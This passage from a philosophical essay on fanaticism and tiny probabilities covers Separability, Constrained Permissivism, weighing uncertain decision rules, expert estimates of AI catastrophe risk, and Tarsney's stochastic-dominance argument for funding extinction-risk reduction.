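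The two goals could also conflict in the future. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly sure that infinite value is impossible. They can use their resources to build a finite utopia or to look for a way to achieve infinite value. If they are fanatics, they will probably devote nearly all of them to the search and continue even as they become increasingly certain that it will fail.

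### Principles that cut both ways

If *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) is right, it is unreasonable to expect either side to win by appealing to general principles. Beckstead and Thomas argue that timid people, who reject long shots, must let events in distant galaxies affect their choices. Their argument relies on Separability, the attractive principle that if one prospect is better than another, it remains better when the same distant events are added to both. Russell grants that applying Separability to simple gambles leads to fanaticism, but shows that the principle can't be true in general if only the number of happy lives matters.

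The proof uses three lotteries. Lottery W is a St Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, depending on how many tosses it takes to get heads. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but always create one life fewer, so W is better than either. The outcomes of X and Y also depend on a separate bonus coin.

| Lottery | Bonus heads, 1 toss | Bonus heads, 2 tosses | Bonus heads, 3 tosses | Bonus tails, 1 toss | Bonus tails, 2 tosses | Bonus tails, 3 tosses |
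|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Stochastic dominance implies that W is better than X and better than Y. Suppose W takes place both on Earth and in a distant galaxy. By Separability, replacing W with X on Earth makes things worse, and then replacing W with Y in the distant galaxy makes things worse again. But X and Y together always produce exactly as many lives as two copies of W, so Separability contradicts stochastic dominance.

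Russell finds a similar problem in Wilkinson's Indus Valley case. That argument relies on the principle that if no answer to a question would make one prospect better than another, then it isn't better before anyone knows the answer. Fanatics violate this principle too. Of two independent St Petersburg-style games, the one with slightly higher prizes is better. But whichever prize a fanatic learns that game gave, the prize is finite, and she prefers the other game to any finite prize, so she will no longer think the game with higher prizes was the better choice.

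Together with stochastic dominance, the principle implies that fanaticism is false. But a weaker version, which covers only questions with finitely many answers, is consistent with fanaticism. Russell proves that this version, combined with Background Independence and some further assumptions, implies fanaticism about gains or about losses.

A fanatic could accept only the weaker principles, on the grounds that infinite cases are too strange to trust. But the original argument was that ancient Egypt is irrelevant because nobody can change it, and this seems just as true when the possible outcomes are infinite. Someone who gives up the general principle needs another reason to rely on it in finite cases. Opponents of fanaticism also have difficulties. For example, they could keep Separability by placing separate limits on the value of nearby and distant events, but then some losses on Earth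 would be too large for any improvement in a distant galaxy to make up for. Russell doesn't claim to know which view is right.

### A range of permissible attitudes

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, distinguishes two claims about what rationality requires. Fanaticism is the claim that a rational person must take any long shot if the prize is large enough, and anti-fanaticism is the claim that she must refuse some long shots, however large the prize. Rationality might require neither, so someone can reject fanaticism without accepting anti-fanaticism. Tarsney recommends a view on which people may have incomplete preferences, so that someone might neither prefer one of two options nor consider them equally good.

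He now defends Constrained Permissivism, which allows a range of attitudes from fairly fanatical to fairly anti-fanatical but excludes the most general versions of both. The St Petersburg game is a reason to exclude unlimited fanaticism, and Tarsney's proof about cyclic preferences is a reason to exclude the opposite extreme.

This middle position fits the arguments better than either extreme, because each side's strongest objections concern the most general form of the opposing view. However, it offers little protection against high-stakes moral views. One funder could set her utility limit at a trillion lives and another at 10^30, and both could be rational even if only the second makes grants with a minute chance of success. Under it, a company whose directors are willing to gamble would also have no reason to stop.

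### Uncertainty about the rule itself

Constrained Permissivism concerns what is rational for someone who knows all the moral facts. A person who is unsure about morality will probably also be unsure how to take her uncertainty into account. She might put most of her credence in a protective rule, such as the screen, bounded utility or discounting, and the rest in maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

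One approach treats these rules like moral views. An option's meta-choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for it are according to a given rule. For each option, the agent multiplies its meta-choiceworthiness under each rule by her credence in that rule and adds up the results.

In Baker's example of bounded utility, the first option won when utility had a limit of 100, but without a limit, a fanatical view with a credence of 0.00001 made the second option win. Suppose the agent is 99% confident that she should use the limit.

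| Option | Rule with a limit (credence 99%) | Rule without a limit (credence 1%) | Expected meta-choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.97 | 10 | 9.97 |
| Second | 5 | 15 | 5.1 |
| Second, if worth 10^12 on the fanatical view | 5 | About 10^7 | About 10^5 |

With the original numbers, she chooses the first option. But if the second option is worth 10^12 on the fanatical view, her 1% credence in the unlimited rule makes her choose the second option. Even a credence of about one in two million would be enough. The limit no longer protects her because it applies only within one of the rules she is weighing. This reasoning has the same form as the Evidentialist's Wager, in which low credence in evidential decision theory can outweigh high credence in causal decision theory.

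The same thing happens in the five decisions. In the table, the agent divides her credence between one protective rule and maximizing expected choiceworthiness. The screen has a 1% threshold, and the objection to the rushed launch is measured by the 95 lives lost in expectation on the objecting views.

| Protective rule | Decision | Advantage of its choice in lives | Advantage of the opposite choice in expected choiceworthiness | Credence in expected choiceworthiness that reverses the decision |
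|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Rushed launch | Waiting, 95 | Launching, 5 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^-27 |
| Screen | Prohibition | Making the grant, 80 | Doing nothing, 10^44 | 8 × 10^-43 |
| Bounded utility | Digital-population grant | Saving 20 lives, 20 | Making the grant, 10^24 | 2 × 10^-23 |
| Difference-making discounting | Digital-population grant | Saving 20 lives, 20 | Making the grant, 10^24 | 2 × 10^-23 |

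No thoughtful person could be that confident that expected choiceworthiness is the wrong rule, given how many philosophers defend it. The prohibition shows that the screen's admission threshold achieves little here. The funder excludes the view that forbids the grant because she gives it a credence of only one in a million. But expected choiceworthiness includes that view, so if she gives the rule even a minute credence, the view affects her decision again.

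The argument from transitivity by Bentham's Bulldog suggests that even a full common scale is unnecessary. The original argument was about doubt over whether value has an upper limit, but it also applies to doubt over whether utility should have one. The agent needs only one case in which a good under the unlimited rule is clearly better than a good under the limited rule. A tiny chance of a large enough prize under the unlimited rule is then better than both.

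Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar conclusion from three assumptions. Every theory of value in which the agent has some credence ranks simple gambles by expected utility. So do her own preferences. Finally, if every one of these theories says that A is at least as good as B, she agrees, and she strictly prefers A if any of them says that it is better. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions,

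u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

where every weight is above zero. If one of the functions has no upper limit, her own function normally has none either, because a bounded function can't cancel an unbounded one. She must therefore be reckless, however little credence she has in recklessness.

### Ways to resist

One reply is that decision rules share no scale, so nobody can say how much more is at stake on one than on another. This reply doesn't apply to discounting, because the discounter and her rival both count lives and disagree only about which probabilities to ignore. It also doesn't refute Harsanyi's theorem, which implies that weights exist and doesn't assume a shared scale. But the weights can be as small as the agent likes, so the theorem guarantees only that some prize would be large enough to change her mind. If she gives the unlimited theory a weight of 10^-60, for example, it won't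 make her choose the digital-population grant over saving 20 lives.

The reply is stronger for the screen, which only passes or rejects an option. The figure of 95 lives in the table is one way to quantify a rejection, but the screen's supporters could say that the number of lives is irrelevant. If they instead said that breaking the screen's rule is infinitely wrong, the slightest credence in the screen would block the launch, and the agent would have the same problem in reverse.

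Another possibility is that no higher-order norm tells people how to act when they are unsure which norms are correct. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that the philosopher Brian Weatherson might take this position. On this view, if bounded utility is the right rule, the agent should follow it even if she is almost sure that it is wrong. The screen's supporters can't easily say this, because the screen is itself a norm for people who are unsure about morality. They would have to explain why a person should take account of her doubts about utilitarianism but not her doubts about the screen.

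The agent could also follow whichever rule she finds most credible, as Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have proposed for moral theories. If she has 60% credence in bounded utility, she uses bounded utility, and the stakes on other rules make no difference. But if she has 40% credence in expected choiceworthiness and 20% in each of the screen, bounded utility and discounting, she maximizes expected choiceworthiness, even though she is 60% confident that some protective rule is right. This method can also recommend bad sequences of choices, as Gustafsson later argued.

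Finally, the agent may doubt whichever method she uses to weigh the rules, and then doubt her method of handling that doubt. Suppose that at each level she has 90% credence in a rule that favours saving 20 lives and 10% in a rule that weighs up the results from the level below. In the digital-population case, each level reduces the weight of the 10^24 lives by nine tenths. She would still choose the grant after 22 levels but not after 23. Her choice would therefore depend on how many levels she considered, and with a larger digital population she would need more levels to reject the grant.

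Someone who is unsure which rule is right must eventually act on one without first weighing her doubts about it. This is also true if she maximizes expected choiceworthiness at the highest level she considers. The swamping argument works only if she has already chosen to add up stakes at that level, so it doesn't prove that she must be a fanatic. If she may make that choice without further justification, it is unclear why she may not choose a protective rule instead.

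Even so, a protective rule may not help much at the higher level. Suppose the funder considering the digital-population grant has 1% credence in expected choiceworthiness and the rest in rules that favour saving 20 lives. If she caps the stakes under any rule at 10^12 lives, expected choiceworthiness still contributes 0.01 × 10^12 = 10^10 lives in favour of the grant, so she makes it. Ignoring credences below a threshold of 10^-5 doesn't help either, since 1% is far above it.

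A screen that compares each option with its best alternative, and considers every rule in which the funder has at least 1% credence, would block the digital-population grant. But it would also block saving 20 lives, because expected choiceworthiness favours the grant. If she also had at least 1% credence in difference-making discounting, neither option would pass in the ordinary grant case either, because expected choiceworthiness favours the grant and difference-making discounting favours saving 20 lives.

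## Whether ordinary work on AI risk depends on tiny probabilities

A protection against fanatical views is too strong if it also stops people from trying to prevent a disaster they have good reason to fear. Difference-making discounting with a threshold of 10^-5 is too strong in this way if the ordinary grant is worth making, because a funder who uses it would ignore a grant that would save an expected 80 lives. A defender could reply that the ordinary grant itself has only a tiny chance of making a difference. Whether that is right depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much one person can do about it.

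### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts. The experts estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They made separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, and the table gives the medians.

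| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant to human workers) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe of this kind could leave more than 7 billion survivors, so extinction should be less likely. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and asked about extinction more directly. One version of their question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Some of that probability may be for futures in which humanity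 loses control but nobody dies.

Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. The median answer to a similar question, put to the audience before a Harvard event on the subject, was between 40% and 60%. Among well-known individuals, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy). In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that it must be possible to prove or disprove a scientific claim.

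Definitions also differ. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of "catastrophic harm" from AI within five years without further safeguards. But the survey counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic harm, so the figure is almost no evidence of how likely extinction is.

These estimates are largely guesswork, and a sceptic could reasonably divide them by ten or a hundred. But she would have to divide 5% by 50 million to reach one in a billion. The catastrophe itself is therefore not a Pascalian possibility for most people who have given an estimate.

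### How much one person changes

The effect of one donation is a different matter. Tarsney considers a donor with $3,500, roughly the charity evaluator GiveWell's January 2025 estimate of the cost of saving a life with vitamin A supplements. He compares saving a life with two estimates of what the same money could do to prevent extinction, neither of which is specifically about AI.

The cautious estimate starts from a 1% risk of extinction by 2100, the median among a group of forecasters with good track records. Tarsney assumes that a tenth of this risk comes from biotechnology. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would remove at least 1% of that tenth. So $250 billion lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10^-5, and $3,500 lowers it by 1.4 × 10^-13.

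The optimistic estimate comes from Benjamin Todd, who thought that $100 billion could lower the total risk by one percentage point. At that rate, $3,500 would lower it by 3.5 × 10^-10. Both calculations assume that every dollar reduces the risk by the same amount.

A researcher may change the risk of extinction more than a donor does. Suppose 10,000 people work on AI safety and together lower that risk by one percentage point. An equal share for each is a reduction of 10^-6, which someone who ignores any difference in probability below 10^-5 would still ignore.

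### When people now alive are enough

The case for this work doesn't have to rely on vast future populations. The world's population is 8.3 billion, according to Scripps News, so if extinction would kill everyone, lowering its probability by 1.2 × 10^-10 saves one life in expectation. On Todd's estimate, $3,500 saves about 2.9 lives this way, compared with one life through vitamin A supplements. On the cautious estimate, it saves about a thousandth of a life, so a donor should buy the supplements instead.

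More generally, saving people now alive is enough to justify the work if lowering the risk by one percentage point costs less than about $290 billion. That reduction would save 83 million lives in expectation, at $3,500 each. The size of the risk limits how much the work can be worth. Eliminating a 5% risk would be worth up to about $1.5 trillion, while eliminating a 0.01% risk, the most that LeCun seems to allow, would be worth less than $3 billion.

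This calculation is too generous because, in the rapid scenario, half of the 10% risk that the Forecasting Research Institute reports falls after 2050, and many people alive today will have died of other causes by then. It is also too strict, because it leaves out catastrophes that kill many people but not everyone. Preventing one that would kill 10% of the population would save 830 million lives.

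The argument still multiplies a large number by a very small one, but the large number is fixed. If a critic shows that a grant is a thousand times less effective than its supporters thought, the supporters can't reply that the future might contain a trillion times more people. Disagreement about the grant is then mostly about the size of the risk and the cost of reducing it, as it would be for flood defences.

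Someone could accept all of this and still refuse to act on a difference of 10^-10. Tarsney argues that this refusal is often impermissible, and his argument doesn't assume that people should maximize expected value.

### Stochastic dominance

The argument starts from stochastic dominance, which compares options by their chances of reaching each level of value. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2019) illustrates this with two tickets for the toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails.

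| Ticket | Chance of at least $0 | Chance of at least $1 | Chance of at least $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Tails | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The Tails ticket dominates, even though the Heads ticket will turn out better if the coin lands heads. If only the money matters, which side of the coin pays is irrelevant, so we could change the Heads ticket to pay its $1 on tails instead without making it better or worse. The Tails ticket would then be at least as good however the coin landed.

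It is hard to see what reason anyone could have for choosing a dominated option, since the option that dominates it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value. Tarsney points out that even the main rivals to expected utility theory rule out choosing dominated options.

A rule against choosing stochastically dominated options excludes very little by itself. For example, a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives does not stochastically dominate a 51% chance of saving 10, because the second option is slightly more likely to save at least 10.

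### Background uncertainty

The requirement becomes much more demanding once we include value that the choice doesn't affect. Tarsney compares doing nothing with a gamble that has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. If we leave out that unaffected value, neither option dominates, because doing nothing is more likely to avoid a loss and the gamble is more likely to save two people.

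Now suppose the agent cares about the total value in the world and is very unsure what that total is. For any given level of value, the gamble helps to reach it if the total would otherwise fall short by up to two lives and the gamble succeeds. It does harm if the total would otherwise have reached that level with less than one life to spare and the gamble fails. Success and failure are equally likely, but success makes the difference across a range of totals two lives wide, compared with only one life for failure.

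If all these totals are about equally probable, the gamble raises the chance of reaching the level. If it does so at every level, the gamble dominates doing nothing. This holds if the probability density, which measures how likely the total is to be near a given value, never changes by more than a factor of two within any range of three lives.

This condition is easy to meet near the middle of a wide distribution but harder to meet at the extremes. If the agent were certain that the total couldn't fall below some minimum, doing nothing would guarantee at least that minimum, while the gamble might leave the total one life lower. Tarsney therefore needs the distribution to have thick tails, meaning that the probability of more extreme totals falls no faster than exponentially. He argues that this is a modest assumption, since nobody knows an upper limit on the size of the universe, for instance,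 and an agent who is unsure which distribution is right will have an overall distribution with thick tails if she gives any credence to a thick-tailed one.

Tarsney's Upper Bound Theorem generalizes the example. If one option has a higher expected value than another and the agent's background uncertainty has thick tails, the first option becomes dominant once that uncertainty is wide enough.

So even an agent with bounded utility must choose it. Suppose her utility rises steeply while the world's total value is near zero and is almost flat elsewhere, and she doesn't know what the total is. Adding one life raises her utility much only if the total is on the steep part. Adding a thousand lives gives her about a thousand times the expected gain, because it is much more likely to move the total across the steep part. When the possible changes in value are small compared with her uncertainty about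 the total, she therefore acts as if her utility had no limit.

The same holds for the version of tail discounting that never favours a dominated option, but not for difference-making discounting or a utility limit on the difference an agent makes. Those last two rules remove the background before comparing the options, so they can recommend dominated ones.

### Where dominance stops

Tarsney's Lower Bound Theorem shows that this argument doesn't apply to some long shots. Suppose a safe bet saves v lives for certain, and a long shot has a probability p of producing something vastly better. The safe bet raises the world's total to a given level whenever the total would otherwise fall short by v or less. The long shot can't raise the chance of reaching any level by more than p, however good its outcome. So if the total has a greater than p chance of falling within some particular range v lives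 wide, the long shot doesn't dominate the safe bet.

For a smooth, bell-shaped distribution, the most likely stretch of that width has a probability of roughly v divided by R. Here R is the interquartile range, the distance between the points a quarter and three quarters of the way through the distribution. The long shot can therefore dominate only if, approximately,

p > v / R.

When the prize is much larger than R and the long shot has the higher expected value, meeting this threshold is also roughly enough for dominance.

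Tarsney gives an example in which an agent is 95% sure that the background total lies between −500 and 500 lives. She can take a gamble with a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two people. The gamble has positive expected value if the chance of saving them is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing above about 25.2%. If success would save 2,000 people, the gamble has positive expected value above 0.025%, but it doesn't dominate until the chance is about 0.3%, twelve times higher. Between those two figures, she may refuse the gamble even though maximizing expected value would require her to take it.

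### The donation of $3,500

To apply this to real donations, Tarsney needs a figure for R. Even the number of people who have ever lived is uncertain by billions. Nonhuman animals add far more uncertainty, because there have been so many of them and nobody knows whether their lives were good or bad on average. Tarsney assumes an average vertebrate counts for at least one ten-thousandth as much as a human, so 10^18 vertebrate lives count for at least as much as 10^14 human lives. He treats 10^14 human lives as a safe lower bound on R.

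The $3,500 could instead save one life, so the threshold is 1 / 10^14 = 10^-14. For the argument from vast stakes to work, the donation must prevent extinction this century and a vast future must then follow. Tarsney thinks it would be too pessimistic to give that future less than a 1% chance if humanity survives, so he divides the reductions in risk by 100.

| | Cautious estimate | Optimistic estimate |
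|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the risk of extinction | 1.4 × 10^-13 | 3.5 × 10^-10 |
| Chance of bringing about a vast future | 1.4 × 10^-15 | 3.5 × 10^-12 |
| Above the threshold if R is 10^14 (10^-14) | No | Yes |
| Above the threshold if R is 10^9 (10^-9) | No | No |

The threshold falls between the two estimates. Tarsney still thinks the donation to reduce extinction risk probably dominates, because a donor unsure which estimate is right should average them. Even a 1% credence in Todd's estimate contributes 0.01 × 3.5 × 10^-12 = 3.5 × 10^-14 to the average, which is enough on its own to meet the threshold.

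The last row uses the figure for R in Tarsney's earlier paper, which he offered as very conservative. Neither estimate comes close with that figure. If past animals don't count, R may be nearer to it than to 10^14. Whether a donor must favour reducing extinction risk over saving a life today could therefore depend, oddly, on the moral importance of prehistoric fish.

### The two grants

In both the ordinary grant and the digital-population grant, the alternative saves 20 lives. With R at 10^14, the threshold is therefore 20 / 10^14 = 2 × 10^-13.

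The ordinary grant lowers the risk of extinction by 10^-8, which is 50,000 times the threshold. The 8 billion lives at stake are also few compared with R, so the grant's higher expected value, 80 lives against 20, makes it dominant. If the uncertainty follows the same kind of thick-tailed curve as in the ancient Egypt example, R needs to be only about 4 billion lives. Someone who accepts stochastic dominance and has this much background uncertainty can't reject the ordinary grant because its chance of success is small, however cautious she is.

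The digital-population grant raises the chance of its intended outcome by 10^-15, or by 10^-16 after allowing for the funder's 10% credence that digital lives count. That increase is 2,000 times too small to require the funder to choose the grant over saving the 20 lives. This would still be true if the digital population were 10^400 instead of 10^40.

However, she doesn't have to save them. Tail discounting with a threshold of 10^-5 still favours the digital-population grant, as does expected value. Dominance can only rule options out, and it rules out neither option here.

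The digital-population grant would also pass the threshold if R were above about 2 × 10^17. A funder who thought an average vertebrate mattered as much as a human would multiply Tarsney's figure by 10,000, giving an R of 10^18. She would then have to make the grant because of her view about vertebrates, which has nothing to do with digital minds.

### Demands that can still be refused

In Tarsney's example of an extreme demand, a person with no symptoms might at any moment be carrying a new pathogen that could wipe out humanity. If 10^52 future lives are at stake, maximizing expected value might require her to avoid restaurants and concerts for the rest of her life and wear full protective equipment to work.

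He thinks she may refuse, because so little of the risk depends on her. Suppose the burden of these precautions on her equals a tenth of the value of a life. With R at 10^14, the threshold is 0.1 / 10^14 = 10^-15. Now suppose there is a one in a million chance that humanity's survival will ever depend on one unsuspecting carrier. If each of 8.3 billion people is equally likely to be that carrier, her chance is about 1.2 × 10^-16. This is below the threshold, so dominance does not require the precautions, even though they would save an expected 10^36 lives.

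The numbers for the pathogen are invented, and the margin isn't large. If the chance that such a carrier will exist were one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, her own chance would be about 1.2 × 10^-14, and she would have to take the precautions. Tarsney expects real cases of this kind to fall below the threshold, but nobody has measured the probabilities involved.

### What the argument assumes

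The most important assumption is that value adds up impartially, so that a distant or long-dead creature contributes to the same total as a neighbour. The funder in the ordinary grant may not accept this. She counts only the people now alive, and if past humans and animals contribute nothing to her total, she has far less background uncertainty. With an R of a billion lives, her threshold is 2 × 10^-8, and her grant falls just short. She can still justify the grant by the lives it saves in expectation, but she can appeal to dominance only if she takes a much wider view of what matters.

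Tarsney replies that a person need not care only about total value. If total value is one of several considerations that add together, she will still have a great deal of background uncertainty. This reply helps with someone who also believes in special duties to her family, but not with someone who gives the past no weight.

Moral uncertainty causes a further problem, because Tarsney's argument is about agents who know the moral facts. Suppose the funder gives one in a million of her credence to a view on which lives she can't affect have no value, so the background total is exactly zero. If she pools all her views into one set of probabilities, there is a one in a million chance that saving the 20 lives lifts the total from 0 to 20. The ordinary grant, with its probability of 10^-8, can't match that chance of reaching 20, so it no longer dominates. Most cautious rules would still favour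 the grant, but a rule could satisfy dominance without doing so.

The background also has to be independent of whether the long shot succeeds, which is doubtful for the largest futures. If humanity can fill the accessible universe, other civilizations may well have filled other parts of the universe, so a world in which the donation leads to a vast future probably already contains enormous value. And if the universe is infinite, its total value may not be a number. Tarsney says little about that case, except that expected value faces problems at least as serious there.

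Barrett gives up dominance between whole outcomes, so he can treat prehistoric animals as irrelevant, as most people would. Tarsney replies that the case for dominance is much stronger than anyone's intuitions about long shots, so if a gamble turns out to be dominant, we have found a better reason to take it. Barrett's alternative also has a drawback for AI policy, because with a threshold of 10^-5 his rule gives the ordinary grant no weight.
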